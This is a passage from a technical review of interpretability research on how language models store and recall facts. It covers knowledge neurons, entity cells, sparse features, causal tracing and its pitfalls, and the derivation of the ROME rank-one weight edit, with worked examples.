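High-scoring neurons may even have nothing to do with the fact. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) found signs of this in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters). Balogh applied the attribution score to 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 neurons for each. Eight neurons each appeared in 16 to 19 of the 20 lists, although the answers were as different as Paris, Jupiter and Au, the symbol for gold.

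Three of these neurons also appear in Niu and colleagues' results for the same model, among the neurons for masculine forms such as "himself". A neuron that the method links to masculine pronouns and to most facts is unlikely to store any one of those facts.

When Balogh silenced each prompt's top 20 neurons, the probability of the right answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose for 17 of the 20 prompts and fell clearly for only one. Balogh's explanation is that many of these neurons push the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", so silencing them raises the probability of an answer already in the residual stream. On this account, the neurons affect which answer the model predicts without storing the answer themselves.

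This rise is odd, because silencing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the right answer's probability. Either the 20 neurons have a very different effect together than separately, or the calculation departed from the formula, for example by ranking scores by absolute value. In the second case, the result would be less relevant to the neurons Dai and colleagues identified, which all have positive scores.

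Balogh also ran two experiments that didn't involve silencing neurons. The first added up the outputs of the layer's neurons for 160 factual prompts, starting with the largest, to see whether they could produce the answer without the rest of the residual stream. The right answer reached the top ten for only 18 prompts. Most of those 18 had few plausible continuations, such as "second" after "300,000 km per", and none were among the 15 prompts about capitals. The second experiment copied the activations of the top 20 neurons from one country's prompt to another's, for five pairs of countries. The model didn't give the first country's capital for any of the pairs.

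All of this evidence comes from Balogh, who studied only the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 20 to 160 prompts. That layer is far from the middle layers where Meng and colleagues place recall. Balogh argues that the facts reach the last layer through attention, but attention heads could be copying what earlier MLP layers retrieved. The results therefore count against facts being stored in the last layer but don't settle whether other layers store them. Balogh also leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts, and the low overlap between relations there suggests that they behave differently.

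### Entity cells

The best recent evidence that single neurons matter to factual recall comes from the model's early layers. Yona and colleagues looked for "entity cells", neurons that respond to a particular person, place or thing. Dai and colleagues had compared paraphrases of one fact, but Yona and colleagues used prompts that share only a subject, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded activations at the last token of the name.

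Some neurons are usually much more active than others, so the researchers first measured each neuron's mean and standard deviation on 399 general prompts. They then expressed its activation on each prompt about the subject as *z*, the number of standard deviations above or below that mean. The stability score is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron whose *z* averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50. One that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores only 24, because it responds less consistently. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate for that subject. Unlike the attribution score, this one takes no account of the answer, so later tests of recall don't simply repeat the selection.

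The first test multiplied the candidate's activation by a negative number. For the Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B, Yona and colleagues measured recall on a scale where 1 is normal and 0 is roughly what the model achieves for an unfamiliar name. With a multiplier of −3, recall about Obama fell to 0.123, while recall about Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 had a similarly selective effect. But a negative multiplier makes the layer subtract the neuron's value from the residual stream, rather than just silencing the neuron, and this could erase information that other neurons also supplied. The test therefore shows that the value's direction matters to recall about Obama, but not that the model would fail without this neuron.

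In a second, reverse test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave that position the average activations across all subjects. They then set the entity cell to a value based on its normal activation for the missing subject. Among 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer returned to the top five predictions in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% without the cell and 1.8% with another subject's cell. Using several neurons instead of one hardly helped, raising the number of subjects that passed from 41 to 42 out of 79.

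That is a large effect for one neuron, though the conditions were favourable. Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each subject, up to 200 standard deviations, and reported the best result. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was in the top five. They also estimated each standard deviation from only two prompts, so it is not very reliable.

The same cell usually ranked first when the researchers misspelled Obama's name or wrote Paris in other scripts, so these cells don't depend on one exact string of letters. But they don't always distinguish between subjects. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. In both pairs the names end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the last token.

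Yona and colleagues repeated the work on six other models. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained further to follow requests, kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 subjects, and 123 cells had selective effects. Results were weaker for Qwen3-8B and weaker still for models from other developers. In the table, a subject passes the second test if its cell restores at least 30% of the answer's normal probability and clearly beats the controls.

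| Model | Subjects with a selective cell (of 200) | Subjects that also passed the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Five subjects out of 200 is too few to support a general account of how Llama or Mistral recalls facts. These models may use several neurons to recall a single fact. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) reports a similar problem inside attention heads. In three of its five models, a causal test and a correlational ranking agreed on which head mattered but not on which single dimension within it. The paper suggests redundancy as the reason. If several units carry the same information, different methods may pick different ones.

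### Access to a subject and storage of a fact

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the Obama cell is active for every question about Obama. The model has to combine the cell's output with the relation in the question, and some mechanism has to produce "Michelle" for a question about his spouse and "Hawaii" for one about his birthplace.

The cell's value may identify Obama, and later layers may use it to look up the facts, which would be stored in those layers' weights. Losing the cell would then make the facts inaccessible without erasing them. Yona and colleagues favour this reading and describe the cells as access points to circuits spread through the model.

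Another possibility is that the value already contains several facts. It is a long vector, and attention heads could in principle read the spouse from one part and the birthplace from another. The experiments don't rule this out, because their results would be the same on either account. Restoring the cell at "X" would bring back the answers, since the later layers are intact, and subtracting it would spoil them.

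The depth of the cells makes the first account more plausible, since nearly all of them are in the first six layers, where a model is still combining the pieces of a name into one subject. A cell that still responds when a name is misspelled or written in another script also looks more like a means of recognizing the subject than a list of facts about it. Researchers could settle the matter by permanently disabling the cell's weights and supplying an equivalent signal from elsewhere. If the model could recall facts about Obama again, those facts could not have been stored in that neuron.

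Scaling the cell up or down affects recall about Obama in general, so changing a single fact requires a more precise edit. In an exploratory trial on one fact, Yona and colleagues searched for a whole vector to add at the cell's layer that would change the model's answer about Obama's spouse while preserving other facts, such as his birthplace.

Language models also probably store too many facts for each to have its own neuron. Gemma-2 2B, a small model from 2024, has about 240,000 neurons. At Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size could hold the attributes of tens of millions of invented people. Even if real models store a hundredth as much, they would have more facts than neurons. Most facts must share neurons with others, although a very common subject such as Obama could still have one largely to itself.

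### Neurons or learned features

If facts share neurons, the features of a sparse autoencoder might separate them better, because the features are built from combinations of neurons. An early test, *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* (2024), found such features no better than neurons at separating a city's country from its continent.

In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with knowledge neurons in two Gemma-2 models, using the same collection of facts as Dai and colleagues. Silencing the most active features lowered the right answer's probability by about 85%, compared with about 45% for knowledge neurons. Removing just the top feature lowered it by about 60%, three times as much as removing the top neuron. Features for a group of relations also stayed largely inactive on unrelated facts,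 unlike the neurons.

The comparison favours features in some ways. The best features came from the residual stream after the MLP layer, so they may carry facts that other layers retrieved, while a neuron contributes only its own value. But features taken from inside the MLP layer did nearly as well, so this can't explain the whole gap. Silencing a feature also means replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction, which can itself do damage.

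Chen and colleagues also trained the models on 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them. The feature-based edit made the model fail on about 70% of reworded questions, compared with 25% for the neuron-based edit. It also preserved about 70% of the answers to unrelated questions, compared with 20%. Both edits set weights in the MLP layers' second matrices to zero, but the neuron-based edit removed a neuron's entire value, while the feature-based edit removed selected numbers within values. This finer control may explain part of the difference.

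Neurons have performed better in more recent work, partly because the methods for choosing them have improved. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units that could reproduce a behaviour while all the others stayed at their average activation. Neurons did somewhat worse than features when chosen with integrated gradients, the kind of score that Dai and colleagues used. With a different score, computed from gradients through a simplified version of the model, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly, and features needed about as many units. Some of the weakness of knowledge neurons may therefore come from the score used to select them.

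Arora and colleagues also traced a question that requires two facts: what is the capital of the state that contains Dallas? They found 257 neurons with high scores and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted into groups such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a strong effect across a set of 50 such questions. The researchers could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases by changing this neuron's activation.

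These groups represent the state, the type of answer and the answer itself. The fact that Austin is the capital of Texas is in how the model gets from one group to the next, not in any one group. One of the three neurons in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words that end in "un", which would make it useful for many answers besides Austin.

Learned features may be more like neurons than they seem. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 transcoders and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same reading and writing vectors. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations. Ye and colleagues had found few such matches, but they studied a middle layer and a transcoder with fewer than twice as many features as the layer has neurons. In a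 late layer of one model, the share of neurons with a matching feature rose from 78% to 93% as Shabalin and Piotrowski widened the transcoder.

They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting point. Most of the features that appeared in both were copies of neurons. Even with a million features, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 you get by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Features that change with the random starting point are poor candidates for the units in which a model stores facts, even if people find them easy to interpret.

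For facts about particular subjects, however, learned features have an advantage over neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 pairs of words, looking for units that respond to a specific pair. The best transcoder feature was most active on the right pair 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. Many names, such as "Space Needle", are pairs of this kind. Copies of neurons are also rare in early layers, where Yona and colleagues found most of their entity cells. Those cells belong to 200 popular subjects, and a less common name may have no neuron to itself. Models with more neurons may have more room for such names. In a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, neurons matched the right pair 20.1% of the time.

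## What does causal tracing measure, and where does it place facts?

A search for single neurons can miss a fact spread over many of them. Causal tracing, the method Meng and colleagues used, works with whole hidden states instead. It compares three runs of the model on the same prompt.

### Three runs of one prompt

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves all its hidden states. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens. The third run uses the same noise, but the experimenter overwrites the hidden state at one token and one layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute from one clean state among many corrupted ones.

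Repeating the third run for every token and layer gives a map of the model. For the Space Needle prompt in GPT-J, this takes 252 restored runs for each sample of noise. Meng and colleagues used ten samples per prompt.

Let *P* be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, *P*₊ its probability in the corrupted run, and *P*₊(*h*) its probability in the corrupted run with the clean state *h* restored. The total effect (TE) is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect (IE) is the part of it that one state repairs:

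$$\mathrm{TE} = P - P_{+} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{+}(h) - P_{+}$$

Hase and colleagues call the indirect effect the tracing effect. For the Space Needle prompt, they report a probability of 0.923 for "Seattle" in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect is 0.922. If restoring one state raised the probability to 0.600 (an invented figure), the tracing effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total effect. Hase and colleagues use this fraction to compare facts because the absolute numbers depend heavily on the answer's probability in the clean run. For example, if noise lowers another answer's probability from 0.27 to 0.08, recovering 65% of the loss adds only 0.12.

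The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt the answer, or there is little to restore. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's starting vectors. Noise a third as strong hardly affected the answer. Other kinds of strong noise gave a similar map with smaller effects.

### Two sites in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The model has 48 layers, which they number from 0. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, and they give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. The main effects of restoration were:

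| What the experimenters restored | Where | Average effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| Outputs of ten adjacent MLP layers | Last subject token, centred on layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Outputs of ten adjacent attention layers | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Outputs of ten adjacent attention layers | Last token of the prompt, centred on layer 32 | about 8 |

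The large effects at the end of the prompt are no surprise, since the prediction comes from that position. The discovery was the site at the last token of the subject, where a single hidden state recovers nearly half of what the noise took away. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% at layer 15. That would make the effect 6.5 points instead of 8.7, so the exact size is uncertain.)

Individual facts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best state at the last subject token separately for each fact, the restored probability averaged 19.5%. Picking the best of many noisy results always raises the average, but some of the increase probably occurs because the effect peaks at different layers for different facts.

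The token that matters most also varies. It is "Windows" for the maker of Windows Media Player and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. GPT-2 XL seems to predict where Madame de Montesson died mainly from the word "Madame", which looks more like a good guess than a memory. Causal tracing doesn't distinguish between guesses and memories, because it only requires the model's answer to be correct.

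### Freezing the MLP layers

A peak in the hidden states is, by itself, weak evidence of where a fact is stored. Restoring a clean state that only identifies the Space Needle could recover the answer if later layers can look up the city, so the peak might mark where the model has recognized the subject rather than where it has retrieved the fact.

Meng and colleagues designed a second test to separate these possibilities. They restored a hidden state as before, but froze the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run. If the restored state only identifies the subject, restoring it can't produce the answer, because the layers that would look up the city no longer respond to it. If the state already contains what those layers add, restoring it should work as well as before.

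When the MLP layers were frozen, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The change came at about layer 18, and freezing the attention layers produced no such change. This is better evidence than the peak itself, because it shows that the answer depends on what MLP layers in the middle of the model do to the subject's hidden state.

From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesized that the model recalls facts in its middle MLP layers while it processes the subject's last token. They call this the localized factual association hypothesis. In their account, each of these layers receives a vector that identifies the subject and outputs properties of that subject. The outputs of several layers add up in the residual stream, and attention heads in higher layers copy the sum to the prompt's last token. They tested the hypothesis by editing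 the model's weights with a method they call ROME.

In the freezing test, a frozen MLP layer still writes output computed from the noised subject to the residual stream, so the test adds wrong information as well as withholding the right information. The test also can't show whether the MLP layers supply the city or only put the subject into a form that some other component needs to find the city.

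### Carrying a fact and storing it

Both tests change activations, but the hypothesis is about weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) compares a base model with a specialized version of it. It treats the effect of restoring an activation as evidence of how information flows and combines, and it intervenes separately on the weights to get evidence about parameters.

The layer where causal tracing peaks can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced a few facts in GPT-2 XL using different wordings. For the Eiffel Tower's city, the peak was at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in", and layer 12 with a wording that began "You can find the". Two wordings about the Space Needle gave peaks at layers 18 and 14.

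These few cases are not a statistical test, but the first two prompts are useful to compare because both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". GPT-2 XL processes text from left to right, so its clean hidden states at those tokens are identical in both prompts. If the peaks are at the subject, the four-layer difference comes either from the random noise or from how later tokens use those states, and not from what the model retrieved while processing the name.

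### Noise or another subject

Starting vectors with that much noise never occur in training, so the model may respond to them in ways that it never does on real text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with a gentler method, which replaces the subject with a similar one. "The Eiffel Tower is in" might become "The Colosseum is in", and the question is which clean activations bring back "Paris". (Activation patching is the general name for experiments that copy activations from one run into another.)

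One experiment on GPT-2 XL compared two ways of corrupting a prompt, adding noise to the subject and swapping in a different subject. It used 145 pairs of prompts and restored the activations of five adjacent MLP layers at a time at the last subject token. The effect of restoring them peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but this peak hardly stood out with swapped subjects. When the number of layers restored together was varied, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects.

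Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and they found signs of this in a task about names. GPT-2 Small has attention heads that complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" by copying "Mary". On normal prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the second "John", the heads put nearly equal attention on the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a swap, but only about half of it after noise.

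However, Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the results with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks swapping gave the sharper peak. The two methods also measure slightly different things. Noise removes most of the model's information about the subject, whereas a swap still leaves it with a landmark in a European capital. After a swap, the unrestored layers raise the probability of "Rome", and the restored layers have to outweigh that effect. A lower peak with swapping would therefore be unsurprising even if noise disrupted nothing.

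Swapping subjects doesn't remove the effect at the subject either. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) swapped subjects throughout *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*. In Pythia-2.8B, a transformer they included for comparison, restoring MLP outputs had an effect at the last subject token but not at the end of the prompt. They restored ten layers at a time, which makes a peak easier to see.

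The choice of score affects the claim about the last subject token in particular. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, which is the model's score for "Paris" before softmax minus its score for "Rome". They added up the effects over all layers and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio of last to middle tokens, using probability | Using logit difference |
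|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

When causal tracing uses noise and measures the logit difference, the middle tokens matter more than the last one. The last token's special role is therefore partly a result of measuring probabilities.

Restored activations can be unnatural whichever corruption is used. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that common interventions often push a model into states it doesn't reach on real text, and that this is sometimes harmless and sometimes harmful. It is harmful when the intervention produces the right answer through a route the model never normally uses.

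Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such routes in four models to see how often interventions would work through them. When the researchers optimized the interventions by training, 81% to 100% of the successes in a pronoun task relied mainly on a planted route. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. That is reassuring about ordinary patching in these models, but the tasks did not involve facts, and none of the interventions added noise to the input.

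### Several layers at once

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten MLP layers or ten attention layers together, because restoring just one generally had a negligible effect. The result for a window centred on layer 17 therefore covers layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the model's depth, and we can't tell from it which of those layers matter.

Restoring a window of layers can also exaggerate a peak. Suppose the corrupted run gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and restoring either of two layers adds 2 to the answer's score before softmax. Restoring one layer raises the probability to about 7%, a gain of 6 points. Restoring both raises it to about 36%, a gain of 35 points, which is almost three times the sum of the separate gains. The extra gain comes entirely from the softmax function, because the two layers' effects on the score simply add together.

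Zhang and Nanda measured the exaggeration in GPT-2 XL by comparing the effect of restoring each window with the sum of its single-layer effects. With noise and probabilities, as in the original experiment, the window peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Single layers showed a weak peak or none. The gap was typically at least 20% in their other settings too. Some of those settings used the logit difference, which is computed before softmax, so softmax can't be the whole explanation. Restoring a run of layers may also keep corrupted information from entering between them, or the layers may do something together that none of them does alone.

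*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is built into the measure. A component's indirect effect also includes interactions, or how much its effect depends on the states of other components. The paper proves that these interactions grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations, and that they are negligible only where the model is close to linear between the two. The strong noise used in causal tracing probably makes that distance large.

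Meng and colleagues took the weak effect of single layers as a sign that information accumulates over several layers, which fits their hypothesis that the outputs of middle layers add up. But the weak effect also means that tracing provides almost no evidence that a particular fact is stored in a particular layer.

### Attention in the early layers

Meng and colleagues found much the same two sites in four other transformers, from GPT-2 Medium to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. But in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, attention in the first few layers had a more noticeable effect at the last subject token.

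Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found this more strongly in another family. They traced 100 facts in each of 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models mostly showed the familiar effect of early MLP layers, but in Qwen-based models, restoring early attention layers had a large effect. They then ran a version of the freezing test, in which they restored a hidden state but set the most important layers of one type back to their corrupted outputs. The table shows how much of the tracing effect this removed.

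| Model | MLP layers | Attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 70% | 31% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89% | 11% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 84% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84% | about 0% |

By this test, the Qwen models depend on MLP layers about as much as the others do, which contradicts the result from restoration. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can bypass a damaged attention layer. In a third experiment, they set the outputs of five adjacent layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens at that position were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers in Qwen models reduced this count substantially. They conclude that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

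That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Early attention heads have to bring "Space" and "Need" to the position of "le" before the model can recognize the landmark, so restoring their outputs would help recall, and blocking them would harm it, even if they held no facts. This reading also explains the low numbers in the table, because those heads matter less once the experimenter has restored a state in which the name is already complete.

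### Models that read in both directions

In a model that processes text from left to right, the last subject token matters for an obvious reason, which is that no earlier position has access to the whole name. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested masked diffusion models, which don't have this restriction. These models start from a text with blanks and fill them in over several steps, and every token can draw on the words to both its left and its right. Park and Jo compared two of them, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary transformers of the same size and depth.

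All four models had a site in the early to middle MLP layers at the last subject token. Dream was initialized from Qwen2.5-7B, the model it was paired with, and may have inherited the site, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The last subject token therefore seems to matter for some reason besides reading order.

The peaks were lower and broader in the diffusion models. To test whether lower confidence alone explained this, Park and Jo compared facts for which both models in a pair gave the right answer a similar probability. For facts with a probability of at least 0.9, restoration at the peak recovered 86% of the loss in LLaMA-3-8B and 49% in LLaDA, and 93% in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% in Dream. It also recovered less in the diffusion models at every lower level of confidence. Park and Jo infer that recall in these models is spread over more layers and positions.

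They also repeated the search in LLaDA and Dream with two other methods, a gradient-based score and setting MLP outputs to zero. Both methods ranked the layers much as tracing did (correlations of 0.90 to 0.98). Some of that agreement is automatic, because neighbouring windows of ten layers share nine layers and this overlap smooths all three curves. Still, the agreement suggests that the site is more than a side effect of the noise used in tracing.

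### A model without MLP layers

Mamba, a 2023 language model, replaces the usual attention and MLP layers with a single block per layer. The block combines information from earlier tokens, passes it through a gate and writes the result to the residual stream. Sen Sharma and colleagues traced 400 facts in a version with 2.8 billion parameters and found the same two sites in its hidden states. The states at the last subject token affected the answer up to about layer 46. After that, the state at the end of the prompt was enough to recover the answer completely.

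No part of the block specialized in the site at the subject the way MLP layers do in transformers. The part that combines tokens had strong effects only at the end of the prompt, much like attention. The gate had somewhat more effect at the subject, but the effect was very weak. When Sen Sharma and colleagues froze each part in turn, all of them mattered at the subject. Freezing the block's final output did the most damage, but this is to be expected because it also cuts off the other two parts.

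The two sites also appear in Mamba, which has no MLP layers, so they don't depend on MLP layers. They might appear in any model that reads the end of a name at its last token and later has to produce the answer at the end of the prompt. The case that transformers store facts in MLP layers therefore depends on the experiments that separate MLP layers from attention, not on the two sites themselves.

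### Spoken and pictured subjects

Qwen2-Audio-7B answers spoken questions, using an audio encoder to process the sound, followed by a language model. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (Chung, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) traced 350 facts in this model by turning written facts into speech, adding noise to the stretch of sound that contained the subject, and restoring about nine layers at a time.

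The effects were strongest in the later layers of the audio encoder (around layers 25 to 31 for one of the two datasets) and in the middle MLP layers of the language model. The subject's first word had a larger effect than its last, unlike in most text models. Chung and colleagues conclude that the encoder and the language model encode facts jointly.

The encoder's role in recalling facts is doubtful. The model has to recognize a spoken subject's name before it can recall anything about the subject, and the name reaches the language model only through the encoder. Restoring the encoder's later layers would therefore bring back the answer even if those layers only recognized the words. Freezing the language model's MLP layers, as Meng and colleagues did, could help distinguish recognition from recall.

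Tracing can also miss a place where a model stores facts. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) examined LLaVA-style models, which add image input to an existing language model. With text alone, the language models had the usual two sites. When the subject came from an image, only the site at the last token of the prompt remained. The paper attributes this to the models being unable to use, for a subject in an image, the early MLP layers that recall facts about a written name. Further training may have changed those layers, but if they still hold the facts, tracing the image prompt won't reveal them, because tracing shows only what a model uses on that run.

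## How does a rank-one edit write a fact into one layer?

Meng and colleagues hypothesized from causal tracing that middle layers store facts about a subject, and they tested this by trying to write new facts into a single MLP layer. If the hypothesis is right, the new fact should hold when the question is reworded, and facts about other subjects should not change. The method they built for this test, ROME, changes one matrix and takes about two seconds per edit.

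### The second matrix as a memory

Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as having its own key and value. ROME instead treats only the second matrix of the MLP layer, *W*, as the memory. A key is the whole vector of neuron activations that enters *W*, and a value is the whole vector that comes out. In GPT-2 XL, a key has 6,400 numbers, one per neuron, and a value has 1,600, the length of a hidden state.

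Suppose the layer should return a particular value for each of many keys. Put the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix *K*, and the values as the columns of a matrix *V*. (The earlier formula for neurons used the same letters for the two weight matrices, which are something else.) A linear associative memory, an idea from the early 1970s, is a matrix *W* for which

$$WK \approx V$$

*W* can return every value exactly if no key is a weighted sum of the others, which is possible for up to 6,400 keys in GPT-2 XL. With more keys, generally no matrix returns every value exactly, and the standard choice is the matrix with the smallest total squared error.

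On this reading, facts share neurons rather than each having its own. The Space Needle's key is a pattern of activity across the layer, and *W* combines the values of all the active neurons into one output. Another landmark could activate many of the same neurons in different proportions and produce a different output.

### Finding the key and the value

To write a fact such as (Space Needle, city, Paris), ROME needs a key that stands for the subject and a value that produces the new answer.

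The key comes from running the model on text that ends with the subject's name. At the name's last token, in the layer to be edited, the experimenter records the neuron activations. The words before the name affect these activations slightly, so Meng and colleagues average over *N* short random texts *x* placed in front of the subject *s*:

$$k_* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

Here *k*(·) is the vector of activations at the last token. The paper's main text gives the number of random texts as 50, but the appendix on implementation gives it as 20. Without any random texts, the overall score on CounterFact fell from 89.2 to 86.1. The edit to GPT-2 XL is made at layer 18, near the centre of the MLP effect in causal tracing.

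The value is harder, because nobody knows which vector means "is in Paris" to the later layers. ROME finds one by trial. It replaces the MLP layer's output at the last subject token with a vector *z*, lets the rest of the network run, and uses gradient descent to adjust *z* until the model answers "Paris". The quantity to minimize is

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

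where *o*\* is the new answer, *p* is the prompt, *P* is the model's normal probability and *P*₍z₎ is its probability with *z* in place. The first term falls as the new answer becomes more likely. The second measures how much the model's predictions change after the prompt *p*′, "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower doesn't turn into something else. The search takes at most 20 steps, changes no weights, and ends with the vector *v*\*.

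This step almost guarantees success on the edited prompt, because the search can return any vector that makes the later layers produce "Paris", even one unlike what the model would have stored if it had learned the fact in training. Evidence about storage therefore has to come mainly from tests of generalization and specificity.

### Inserting the pair

The remaining task is to find a new matrix *Ŵ* that returns exactly *v*\* for *k*\* and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

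$$\text{minimize } \|\hat W K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The square matrix *C* = *KK*ᵀ measures how strongly each pair of neurons is active together across the existing keys, and *C*⁻¹ is its inverse. The superscript *T* turns a column of numbers into a row. *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the gap between the wanted output and the current one. Dividing this gap by the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\* gives the vector Λ, scaled so that the edited matrix maps *k*\* exactly to *v*\*.

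A column times a row gives a matrix of rank one, so all its columns are multiples of a single vector. ROME adds a different multiple of the same vector, Λ, to the value of each neuron in the layer. This can alter all of the roughly 10 million weights in the matrix, but 8,000 numbers are enough to specify the change.

A matrix *W* with the smallest squared error satisfies *WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ. The new matrix must also satisfy *Ŵk*\* = *v*\*, which adds a term to its equation: *ŴKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, and multiplying on the right by *C*⁻¹ gives the update. Substituting the update into *Ŵk*\* = *v*\* determines Λ.

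No one has a list of the keys that a layer stores, so Meng and colleagues estimate *C* from the neuron activations at 100,000 Wikipedia tokens, including ordinary tokens as well as names. The sample size doesn't affect the scale of the edit, because multiplying *C* by a constant leaves the update unchanged.

The derivation assumes that *W* is the best fit to some set of stored pairs, but the formula doesn't depend on this. If *V* is defined as whatever *W* returns for the keys in *K* before the edit, then *W* fits those pairs perfectly and the same update follows. The formula changes one output of a matrix while disturbing the others as little as possible, and it would work even if the matrix held no facts. The algebra therefore can't confirm that the model stores facts in this layer.

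### An example with two neurons

Let *W* and *C* both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so that *W* returns every key unchanged. The edit should make the key *k*\* = (1, 0) return *v*\* = (0, 1). The current output is (1, 0), so the gap is (−1, 1). *C*⁻¹*k*\* is (1, 0), the divisor is 1, and Λ is (−1, 1). The new matrix is

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

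The key (0, 1) has nothing in common with *k*\*, and its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps *k*\* by 0.6, so its output moves by 0.6 of the gap, from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). In general, the output for any key *k* moves by the gap times

$$\frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

The role of *C* is easier to see when some keys are more common than others. The identity matrix is the *C* of a layer that has received (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each. Suppose it has also received (0.6, 0.8) nine times. *C* then has the rows (4.24, 4.32) and (4.32, 6.76), and the same edit gives different results:

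| Key | Output before | After, with *C* the identity | After, with (0.6, 0.8) common |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.64, 0.36) |
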